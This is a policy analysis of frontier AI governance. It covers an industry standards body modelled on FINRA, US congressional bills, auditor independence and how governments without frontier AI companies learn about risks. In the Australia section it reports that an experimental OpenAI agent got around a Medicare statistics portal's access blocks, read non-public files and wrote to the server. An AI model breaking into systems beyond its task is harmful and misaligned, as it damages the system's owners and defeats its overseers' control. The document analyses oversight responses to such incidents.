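The tests would cover hacking, biological threats, and signs that a model was deceiving people or getting around its safeguards. The companies would help write the first tests, but the body would later write secret ones of its own, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to answer them. Hassabis expected the industry to pay most of the cost, since the body would need a lot of computing power and staff with rare skills. He also thought the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough.

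Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of the year. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then favored a tougher option, a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block model releases from its first day.

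### The government drops out

The White House seemed interested at first. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, cites a Bloomberg report of 17 July that officials were reviewing a FINRA-based proposal developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement. Officials drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled.

Two summaries of reporting by The Information, a technology news outlet, explain the order's failure differently. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes it to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that the order lacked enough support inside the administration. Both may be right, since officials could have shared the executives'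 doubts or given way to them. According to 李, the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Google and Anthropic. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group at the end of the year or early in 2027. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

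The details come from people who spoke to The Information anonymously, so the companies may still change them. The authority would have four tasks:

- support outside testing of models before release
- write rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices
- set the qualifications for independent auditors

The working group had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubted that it had enough resources.

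The companies had not settled the membership rules either. The first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run. The authority would write the benchmarks used to decide which models need assessment, so these companies could later come under rules they had not helped to write.

People discussed for the top jobs included Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) adds that the companies had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June, about becoming chief executive. Paul Christiano, a possible scientific adviser, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. Although several of these people are independent of the industry,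 the companies would choose them.

### Who objected

The objectors do not all want the same thing. Huang doubts the danger. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him calling predictions of AI destroying humanity "not grounded on science". Nvidia also sells chips to nearly everyone who trains large models, so a slowdown would reduce its sales.

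Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accepts that AI needs rules but has accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In his view the dispute is over who writes the rules, "who gets to participate" and whose interests they protect.

Developers of open models worry about Hassabis's plan for companies to work with the standards body to fix critical weaknesses found after a release. They cannot recall copies that people have downloaded, while a company that runs a model on its own servers can fix it for every user at once. Rules written by three companies that keep their best models on their own servers could easily treat that arrangement as normal. Hassabis proposed board seats for open-source representatives, which would help only if those members could change the rules.

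李 reports a more basic complaint from a person involved in the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier industry group that the same three companies founded with Microsoft. The person said companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new organization, which may not solve the problem.

### How FINRA works

In 1938 Congress let American stockbrokers form an association to write and enforce its own rules under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates financial markets. William O. Douglas, then the SEC's chairman, wanted the government to keep a "shotgun" behind the door in case the arrangement failed. The association has been called FINRA since 2007, when it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

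FINRA supervises more than 3,000 firms. It files its proposed rules with the SEC, which publishes them for comment and must approve most of them before they take effect. Its board must have more public representatives than industry representatives. Its examiners inspect firms' records regularly, visiting riskier firms more often. It can fine, suspend or expel a firm, which can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2021 FINRA ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million in fines and compensation, its largest penalty at the time.

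Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that brokers fund FINRA through membership fees. But Congress made membership compulsory in 1983 for brokers who deal with the public, and there is only one FINRA, so a broker that dislikes its examiner cannot take its fees to a more lenient one.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal, July | SAFA, as reported in September |
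|---|---|---|---|
| Government supervision | SEC | Federal oversight | None planned |
| Rules | SEC approves most changes | The body writes the tests, at first in consultation with companies | The authority writes them |
| Board | Public members outnumber industry members | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Not announced |
| Membership | Compulsory for brokers who deal with the public | Voluntary at first; later, models must pass tests for US deployment | Undecided |
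| Checks | Regular inspections of firms | Tests of models before release | Standards for outside tests; its own testing under discussion |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Eventually, no US deployment for a model that fails | Not announced |

FINRA has also missed two of the largest frauds in American history. The financier Allen Stanford sold investors about $7 billion in fraudulent certificates of deposit from his bank in Antigua. A committee appointed by FINRA reported in 2009 that people had warned FINRA about Stanford years earlier, but its staff had doubted that the certificates were securities and so doubted their authority to act. California's AI law missed the Hugging Face break-in for a similar reason.

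The other fraud was Bernard Madoff's. He had chaired the Nasdaq stock market and served on the board of FINRA's predecessor, whose examiners inspected his brokerage regularly. FINRA had no authority over investment advice, where the fraud took place. The SEC did have that authority and had received detailed warnings about Madoff, but it missed the fraud too. The record is therefore as bad for government inspectors as for private ones.

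The SEC's supervision catches FINRA's mistakes and also makes FINRA's power over companies lawful. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case, because the Constitution limits how much government power a private body may use without supervision. An AI standards authority that no agency supervised would therefore have trouble getting legal power to keep a model off the market. It could set conditions for its members, but they could leave.

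Government supervision also matters for a slowdown. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, and an agreement among AI companies to hold back their models might look like a violation. The companies would have a much better defense if the government ordered or closely supervised the slowdown. Gomez's word "cartel" is unfair to a body that only writes testing standards, but the word would be harder to dismiss if SAFA tried to do what Hassabis suggested in July.

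FINRA's size also protects it, because the system can carry on without any one of its 3,000 brokers. AI has perhaps half a dozen companies at the frontier, and SAFA would lose much of its value if one of its founders left. Each founder could therefore threaten to leave in order to weaken a standard it disliked.

### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious alternatives in Congress to the companies' planned authority. Each bill would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee the testing of advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones.

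The FRONTIER Act came first. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that members of both parties introduced it on 23 July, nine days after Hassabis published his proposal. Its duties depend on the size of the company. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the tiers in the July version:

- Any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
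- Companies that have also taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years must publish a safety framework, follow it, and undergo an independent audit every year.
- Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must also hire an independent verification organization to assess their safety continuously.

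A verification organization would need a federal license. To get one, it would submit a plan listing its planned tests and methods, and show that it was independent of the AI industry. It would judge whether a company had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is.

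That definition gives the companies a lot of discretion. A developer can use sales and customers as evidence of its model's benefits, while the chance of a catastrophe is largely guesswork. Everyone bears the risk, although the benefits go mainly to the developer and its users. The old Atomic Energy Commission's standard, no "undue risk", also let whoever applied it decide how much risk was acceptable.

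If a verifier found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the commerce secretary. The secretary could then restrict the model, including its use inside the company. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, after which the secretary would need a new finding to renew it. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, ten times the July bill's usual maximum and far above California's.

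The July version would also have stopped states from adding new duties on transparency, auditing or incident reports for frontier AI. Neither Trahan's revised version nor the other two bills override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable political shift. The change may have lost Trahan's bill some support, since Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the July version, has not formally joined the new one.

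Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring a license for each advanced model before release. It also relies on independent verification organizations for testing. Hashim and colleagues think the act would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. The June export controls on Anthropic's models showed that the government could already block some access, but no law specifically set out when it should.

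The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is the only one of the three with backers from both parties. It would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people.

Under the SAFE AI Act, CAISI could require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people meaningfully in charge of development. Hashim and colleagues interpret the Act as giving CAISI enough power to ban fully automated AI research. None of the company frameworks gives outsiders comparable power.

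| | Who writes the standard | Who tests | Who can block a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFA | The authority the companies found | Outside testers, perhaps also the authority | No one named so far |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Each company, above a federal minimum | Licensed verification organizations | Commerce secretary, in an emergency |
| MONITOR Act | Federal regulator | Independent verification organizations | Federal regulator, by refusing a license |
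| SAFE AI Act | Federal regulator | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce secretary |
| White House accord | Each company, for its own controls | An auditor the company hires | No one, under the accord itself |
| Amodei's November plan | Federal law | Outside testers and evaluators inside the companies | The government |

The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control both houses in the next Congress, but President Trump, who has dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", could veto whatever they pass.

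### The White House deadline and Amodei's plan

For now the companies have only voluntary deadlines. The accord they signed with the White House in September had no dates until 3 December, when SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic met the administration's AI task force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and he supervised FINRA when he ran the SEC from 2017 to 2020. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

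The January deadlines for internal controls and compliance reviews are looser, because the companies only "aim" to have a board committee meet by then. According to a Chinese summary of Semafor's report, nobody has fully defined the "critical areas" these controls must monitor. An auditor could therefore find that a company had met every commitment even if nobody had examined what was most likely to go wrong.

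Meta and Nvidia signed this accord after their chief executives helped stall the White House's regulator. The accord is much less demanding than the regulator would have been, and its terms are the same for the two companies as for their rivals.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed a law with mandatory risk assessments, testing by outsiders, and evaluators working inside the companies. It would let the government stop dangerous training runs as well as releases. He opposes a general pause, but he suggested a delay of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to help build its successor.

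His plan is closer to the SAFE AI Act than to the authority his own company is helping to found. Companies often support a strict law while preparing for a weak one, and this need not be hypocritical, because SAFA could start work long before Congress passes anything. But once an industry body is working, legislators may decide they no longer need to act. The companies' published frameworks had a similar influence in California, which built its law around them.

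### Who pays the auditor

Most of these plans rely on auditors, and whoever pays an auditor can influence the result without bribery. Credit ratings are the usual example. Companies that sell bonds pay agencies to rate the bonds' safety, and before the 2008 financial crisis the agencies gave their top rating to mortgage investments that then collapsed. An agency that was too strict risked losing the next job to a competitor. Nguyen and colleagues consider this the closest parallel to AI companies funding their own evaluators.

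The July text of the FRONTIER Act includes rules meant to limit the conflict of interest. A company may pay its compliance auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other. Verification organizations must disclose their funding sources and audit their own staff for ties to the industry, and Congress's auditors must report every year on how independent these organizations are.

Under the bill, the government must revoke a verifier's license if a model the verifier approved turns out not to have met the safety standard, unless the verifier had already identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company failed to make. This gives verifiers a reason to document the problems they find. Fathom, a group that supports the bill, argues that competition will lead verifiers to improve their methods and that revocation will remove poor verifiers.

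Revoking licenses works best when failures are frequent enough to expose bad verifiers. If catastrophes are rare, as we hope, a lenient verifier could keep its license and its clients for years. Companies still choose which verifier to hire, and competing for their business pushes verifiers toward leniency.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing who pays auditors can change what they report. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were above it. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a trial they ran with the state's regulator. For a random group of factories, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a set fee from a central pool, and other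 technicians rechecked some of the readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so the payment alone may not explain the result. Measuring smoke is also much simpler than judging whether an AI model is dangerous, because the regulator could send someone else to measure the same chimney. But a central pool would be easy to copy. The companies could pay a compulsory fee, as brokers do, and a public body could choose the auditors.

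Nguyen and colleagues want separate organizations to write the standards, run the testing equipment and carry out the evaluations. No industry money would fund the standard-writing, though companies could pay for the shared equipment. This deals with the conflict of interest better than the plans based on one body, but someone would have to find public or charitable money, and a standard-writer without contact with the companies might not know what is feasible.

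### Getting the auditors in

An independent auditor is of little use if the company decides what the auditor sees. Nguyen and colleagues note that evaluators now get access to models at the company's discretion, under confidentiality agreements that cover one release at a time. An evaluator who wants access to the next model therefore has a reason to avoid embarrassing the company over the current one.

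*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes a fuller kind of audit. Miles Brundage is a former OpenAI policy researcher who now runs an institute that promotes outside auditing. He and his co-authors argue that publishing more will not be enough, because some information about models is legitimately secret and outsiders would need expert help to interpret the rest. They want auditors to see confidential material under secure conditions, check the company's claims against it, and examine how the whole company works as well as its individual models.

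The proposal also ranks audits on a scale of four "assurance levels". The lowest level covers audits that examine particular systems for a limited time. The highest calls for continuous checking that would work even if the company were trying to deceive the auditor, but this is an aim for future research, and auditors can't yet provide it. A public scale would let readers distinguish a thorough audit from a quick one, which matters because six companies are about to announce that they have hired auditors.

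The FRONTIER Act would give verification organizations much of this access by law, including the right to see a company's unredacted records at any time. The SAFE AI Act proposes putting government evaluators inside the company. They would probably learn more, because they could see what staff worry about before anyone writes a report. But they might also come to see problems as the company does, and some would hope to work there later.

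Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, and his co-authors warn that a testing body with early access to every leading model would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Results showing how a model could help build a weapon might need to stay classified, in which case the public could not check the body's conclusions.

### Capture, and a barrier to rivals

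David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge has reasonable support in Stigler's theory that industries seek regulation to keep out newcomers. Anthropic can afford lawyers, security staff and months of testing more easily than a small company can.

But the charge fits Amodei's plan poorly. The plan targets the companies with the strongest models, and its wait of 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next would hurt whoever was ahead, because rivals could use the time to catch up. The plan also gives the final decision to the government, over which Anthropic had little control in 2026. The FRONTIER Act's spending thresholds protect newcomers too, as supporters argue in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. A company that had spent less than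 $1 billion over three years would be exempt from the audits.

Sacks's charge fits SAFA better. Three leading competitors would write the standards, decide which models need testing and set the qualifications for auditors, and no one in government could reject their decisions. Even if all their rules were sensible, other companies would have no one to appeal to. SAFA would exempt smaller developers, but it could narrow the exemption whenever it updated its benchmarks. A large customer or an insurer might also start requiring SAFA's approval from companies that had never joined.

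The companies asked for federal oversight, and the White House told them to start without it. The plan's supporters can fairly cite this to defend starting without a public regulator, but it does not explain why the authority could not give outsiders a majority on its board, publish its drafts for comment, or commit to coming under federal supervision once a law allows it. FINRA's public members and open rulemaking need the SEC's backing to be fully effective, but a private body can copy both without permission.

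### Whether the government can staff it

The federal government may not have the people to test frontier models itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one blueprint for federal rules, warns that a testing requirement would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep pace with new models. Nguyen and colleagues add that people who can test these models in a scientifically valid way increasingly work in the private sector. Europe's AI Office already has this shortage.

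The FRONTIER Act would give a lot of work to an office that does not exist yet. The July text introduces the new under secretary for AI security in its list of definitions and gives this official 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks, the licensing of verifiers, and which changes to a model or framework count as significant. One critique is titled *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*.

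Private verifiers are supposed to solve the staffing problem, but they would recruit from the same small pool of experts and need a government office capable of judging their work. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that with only about five leading companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors. A few dozen well-paid specialists might be enough to do the testing, whereas FINRA has to inspect thousands of brokers.

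The government would have to match or nearly match the companies' salaries. A compulsory fee on the companies would pay for that without letting them choose their examiners. Hassabis was right that industry would have to supply much of the money. Brokers have funded their own regulator for decades, but that regulator answers to the SEC.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it passed, though the commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models. The six companies that signed the White House accord are due to hire their auditors this month. The licenses proposed in the FRONTIER Act do not exist, and in September SAFA was still planning its own qualifications for auditors, so each company will decide for itself who is competent to examine it.

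## States without frontier AI companies

Congress can write rules for OpenAI because OpenAI is an American company. Most governments have no frontier developer at home, though their citizens use the same models and face the same risks. In July 2026 a scientific panel at the United Nations reported that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent, which leaves about 10 percent for all other countries combined (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

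Governments of states without frontier AI companies can learn a fair amount about released models. Their experts can question a chatbot as any customer does, download and study an open model, and read any safety report the developer publishes. They cannot see how a closed model behaves without its safeguards, or which test results the developer left out. They know least about unreleased models, which companies train, test and use internally before the public hears of them.

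### How Australia found out

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an experimental OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked it to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The agent got around the portal's access blocks, read non-public files and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached medical records.

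The Australian government heard about OpenAI's Medicare breach almost twelve weeks after it happened. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI's security staff had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September they wrote to a public inbox for cybersecurity tips, where nobody noticed the message until the next afternoon. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.

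The agency could in principle have caught the intruder itself, because the break-in was on its own server. Governments can monitor their own networks without any company's permission, much as non-nuclear states could record foreign tests on their own seismometers. But the server's logs would probably not have shown that the intruder was an AI model acting without instructions, or what else it had tried that night. OpenAI's records showed both, including that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian government institute.

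Australia had no rule specifically requiring AI companies to report such behavior. Reports under California's law go to a California office, and reports under Europe's go to Brussels.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

Governments without frontier companies can also pool what they know. They have five main international channels for doing so:

| Channel | Who takes part | Access to unreleased models | Who pays | Rule or company conduct it changed |
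|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly | No | UN's existing budget, voluntary donations | None known |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members, companies, charities, academics | No | UN's existing budget, voluntary donations | None known |
| International AI Safety Report | More than 100 experts, with advisers from about 30 governments | No | Britain provides the secretariat | Reportedly, parts of California's SB 53 and Chinese AI law |
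| Network of national AI institutes | Ten founding members | Only some members, by agreement with companies | Each member | None known for the network as a whole |
| AI summits | Whomever the host invites | No | The host, and guests for their own travel | Several companies' first safety frameworks |

The General Assembly created the two UN bodies in August 2025, and its *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) limits both to civilian AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses "existing research" and publishes a yearly report that must not prescribe policy. The panel has no power to inspect a company or demand its data. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The resolution invites companies as well as governments to donate, provided the donations are public, and suggests using the money to help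 people from developing countries attend.

Governments disagreed about whose influence to keep out of the UN's AI panel. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls that the bloc wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and have more say in nominations. Richer countries opposed any such government involvement. Nearly everyone wanted to protect the panel from technology companies, yet four of its forty members work mainly for large American ones. These four may be among the few who have seen an unreleased model, but their employers would be unlikely to let them describe it.

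The UN's climate panel takes six to seven years to complete each round of reports, and governments approve the summaries. The AI panel reports every year without government approval, so it can keep up with the technology better, but no government has committed itself to the findings. The United States opposed the panel from the start. The Inquirer quotes an American delegate named Lovelace as saying that "we will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence.

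The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. The report's central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. The co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicize the evidence.

Five days later the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000 people, with delegations from 163 countries. The co-chairs had earlier given a figure of 2,200 people from over 100 countries, according to Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Both country counts are far above the two dozen delegations at the 1966 space treaty talks. The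 co-chairs came from El Salvador and Estonia, and more than half the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, according to Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

In the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. So states without the technology do not necessarily want the strictest rules, because many governments worry at least as much about never having it as about what it might do to them.

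The Dialogue's co-chairs published a summary in September with four areas of "emerging convergence". One of these, according to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, is that no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone. Few governments would dispute that, and it requires nothing of anyone. Before the meeting, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, had proposed six concrete results, beginning with a global framework for evaluating frontier models. The first session adopted none of them, but the center had expected them to take two sessions, so it is too early to call the plan a failure.

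### The safety report, the institutes and the summits

The International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, grew out of the first AI summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023. Government advisers comment on drafts, but the writers control the text. For a small country, the report is probably the best free substitute for a national team of specialists.

The report's influence seems to have been greatest in places that already have frontier companies. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary of a July 2026 expert discussion, SB 53's reporting rules draw partly on the report, and its categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appear in Chinese AI law. The summary does not name the speakers, which makes the claims harder to check. It also comes from Brookings, a think tank that takes donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

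Bengio also helped write the European code. Governments that rely on the same few experts get consistent advice but have little chance of noticing what those experts have missed.

The national institutes have technical staff. Ten members founded their network in November 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In their first joint exercise, they tested Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone could download. Access to unreleased models depends on separate agreements. The American institute, CAISI, had such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024 and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. An executive order in June invited developers to give the US government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release, but testing was not a stated purpose.

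Britain's institute also gets early access. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that OpenAI had fixed some of them. But Britain is not typical of states without frontier AI companies, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and the government started the institute with £100 million. The review that followed the Medicare breach asked Australia's institute to consider what capacity it would need to evaluate models.

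The access is also voluntary, so a company could end it as easily as the Soviet government could shut down the seismic stations in Kazakhstan.

The summits have produced the clearest change in companies' behavior. The Seoul pledge set the Paris summit in February 2025 as the deadline for publishing safety frameworks, and Meta and Amazon published their first that month. But the pledge gave nobody outside the companies a say in what the frameworks contained. New Delhi hosted a summit in February 2026, and Switzerland will host the next in 2027.

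Company executives have become more involved in international diplomacy. In June 2026 France invited the heads of several AI companies to a working lunch with the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies. The following month the UN's telecommunications agency helped launch a commission of about 44 members, including the leaders of countries such as Rwanda, Togo and Kazakhstan and executives from Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic. The commission gives small states contacts they could not easily get otherwise. Its stated priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, a worthwhile goal that gives the companies and these states little to disagree about.

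### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China host most frontier AI developers. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. If an American AI agent got into a Chinese power company's computers, officials could use the channel to explain what had happened before anyone in Beijing took it for an attack.

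Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterward that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but did not say what these were. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026) compares the two versions. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

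An unwritten promise has some value, since each leader knows what he told the other. But other governments cannot quote it or complain that someone has broken it, and lawyers would struggle to use it as evidence of *opinio juris*. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its published account. If Bessent is right, the newer, unwritten promise covers far more but is much harder to prove.

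Public protests by other governments over their exclusion from these talks are hard to find. Participants in the July discussion had worried more broadly that AI diplomacy was splitting into two camps. Twenty-nine countries had signed an agreement to create China's World AI Cooperation Organization, with no Western members and few African ones. Some participants thought it was mostly for show. Twenty-four countries had joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains, and many of them wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models.

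That worry was reasonable, because the June export controls on Anthropic's models had shown that a decision in Washington can cut a country off from American AI.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained about the Medicare breach in a speech at the UN in September and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). On the day Australia made the breach public, AI developers were speaking to the Security Council about the need for safeguards (White, *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach*). The United States and China can each veto any action the council might take on the issue.

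### Market access: Australia's plan

A government does not need to understand a model in order to fine the company that sells it. On 10 November Albanese announced a new regulator and binding duties for frontier developers. So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, lists six. Companies would have to:

- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment
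- identify and reduce major risks from their models
- tell the government about cybersecurity incidents
- allow independent assessment of their models
- publish and maintain safety and security frameworks
- keep up with standards as the technology changes

Australia's proposed safety duties would apply to every frontier company operating in the country, with significant penalties for breaking them, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The government has not set a date for introducing the bill, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026), though ministers expect to legislate in 2027. The government has accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but several are only that officials consider a measure, such as making it a crime to fail to prevent harmful conduct by a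 model.

A state without a frontier AI company can still get one to change its product by enforcing its own laws. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. ChatGPT returned four weeks later with clearer privacy information, a form for opting out of training and a check on users' ages. The officials did not need to know how the model worked, because they were enforcing a general law on personal data.

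In February 2021 Facebook blocked news in Australia to protest a bill that would make it pay publishers, and restored it about a week later after the government agreed to amend the bill. Australia's market of some 28 million people is worth having, but a company can do without it for a while. The EU, with about 450 million people, is in a much stronger bargaining position, even with few staff to enforce its rules.

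The size of the market matters less if a rule costs companies little. Most of the six duties resemble what the same companies already do for the EU, so they would have little reason to leave Australia to avoid them. The drawback is that Australia would be adopting norms that others drafted. OpenAI has offered to work with the government on the legislation, and it will know more than the officials about what each clause would require.

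In June, the plan's duty to report incidents would have dealt with the four weeks between OpenAI's internal record and its email, but not the eight weeks before that, when OpenAI itself apparently had not noticed the incident. Dealing with those eight weeks depends on the plan's first duty, security controls during development, which an Australian regulator would have to enforce on tests run on computers overseas.

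The expertise gap also affects enforcement. Anna-Maria Arabia, who heads the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, said the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain, and she wants to "attract training compute". Data centers in Australia would give inspectors facilities to examine and skilled people a reason to stay, but companies could also threaten to withdraw them. Arabia named copyright licensing as the first obstacle to training models in Australia, and Albanese has promised artists control over whether companies train on their work.

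Her argument goes too far, since Italy got its changes without any training compute. Still, checking whether a model is dangerous is much harder than checking whether a website has a privacy notice. Australia could instead hire evaluators from abroad, or accept assessments by the British or European offices if those offices would share them.

The government is also promoting the same standards to investors. Austrade's *Australia to develop world-first framework for AI investment* tells them that the standards will speed up approvals. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reports that in July Albanese warned against "subcontracting our national sovereignty and security to the control of foreign monopolies" in a speech in which he also courted frontier AI companies. Both aims are sensible, but together they would give the regulator the same motive for leniency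 that the old US Atomic Energy Commission had.

### A room for everyone or a deal between two

The Geneva meeting gave people good reason to doubt broad forums. More than 160 countries attended and the United States was hostile to international authority over AI, so the co-chairs could record only points that no country objected to. Several participants in the July discussion found the Dialogue abstract and doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless Washington and Beijing first cooperated on specific issues. The space treaty supports their view, since the United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of it between themselves and it has lasted.

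So far, though, the bilateral talks have been no more specific. The meeting in Shenzhen produced one vague phrase from each president and an unwritten promise about military decisions. The case for these talks rests on what the two governments could do, because together they have jurisdiction over nearly all the companies whose conduct would have to change. Countries voting in Geneva cannot make those companies slow their training runs.

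The objection that bilateral rules lack legitimacy is weak when the United States and China agree to warn each other about accidents or to restrain their own armies. They need nobody's permission to do these things, and everyone else would be safer if they did. The objection is strong when they decide how much risk other countries must accept or who may use the best models, because the people who bear the consequences have no say in either government.

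Australia's experience suggests a simple, useful rule that a company must promptly tell a government when one of its AI agents has broken into that government's systems. The incident channel, as announced, connects only Washington and Beijing. Governments can write such a rule without knowing how models work, and the affected governments are the best judges of what they need to be told and how soon. The rule would also place very little burden on an honest developer.

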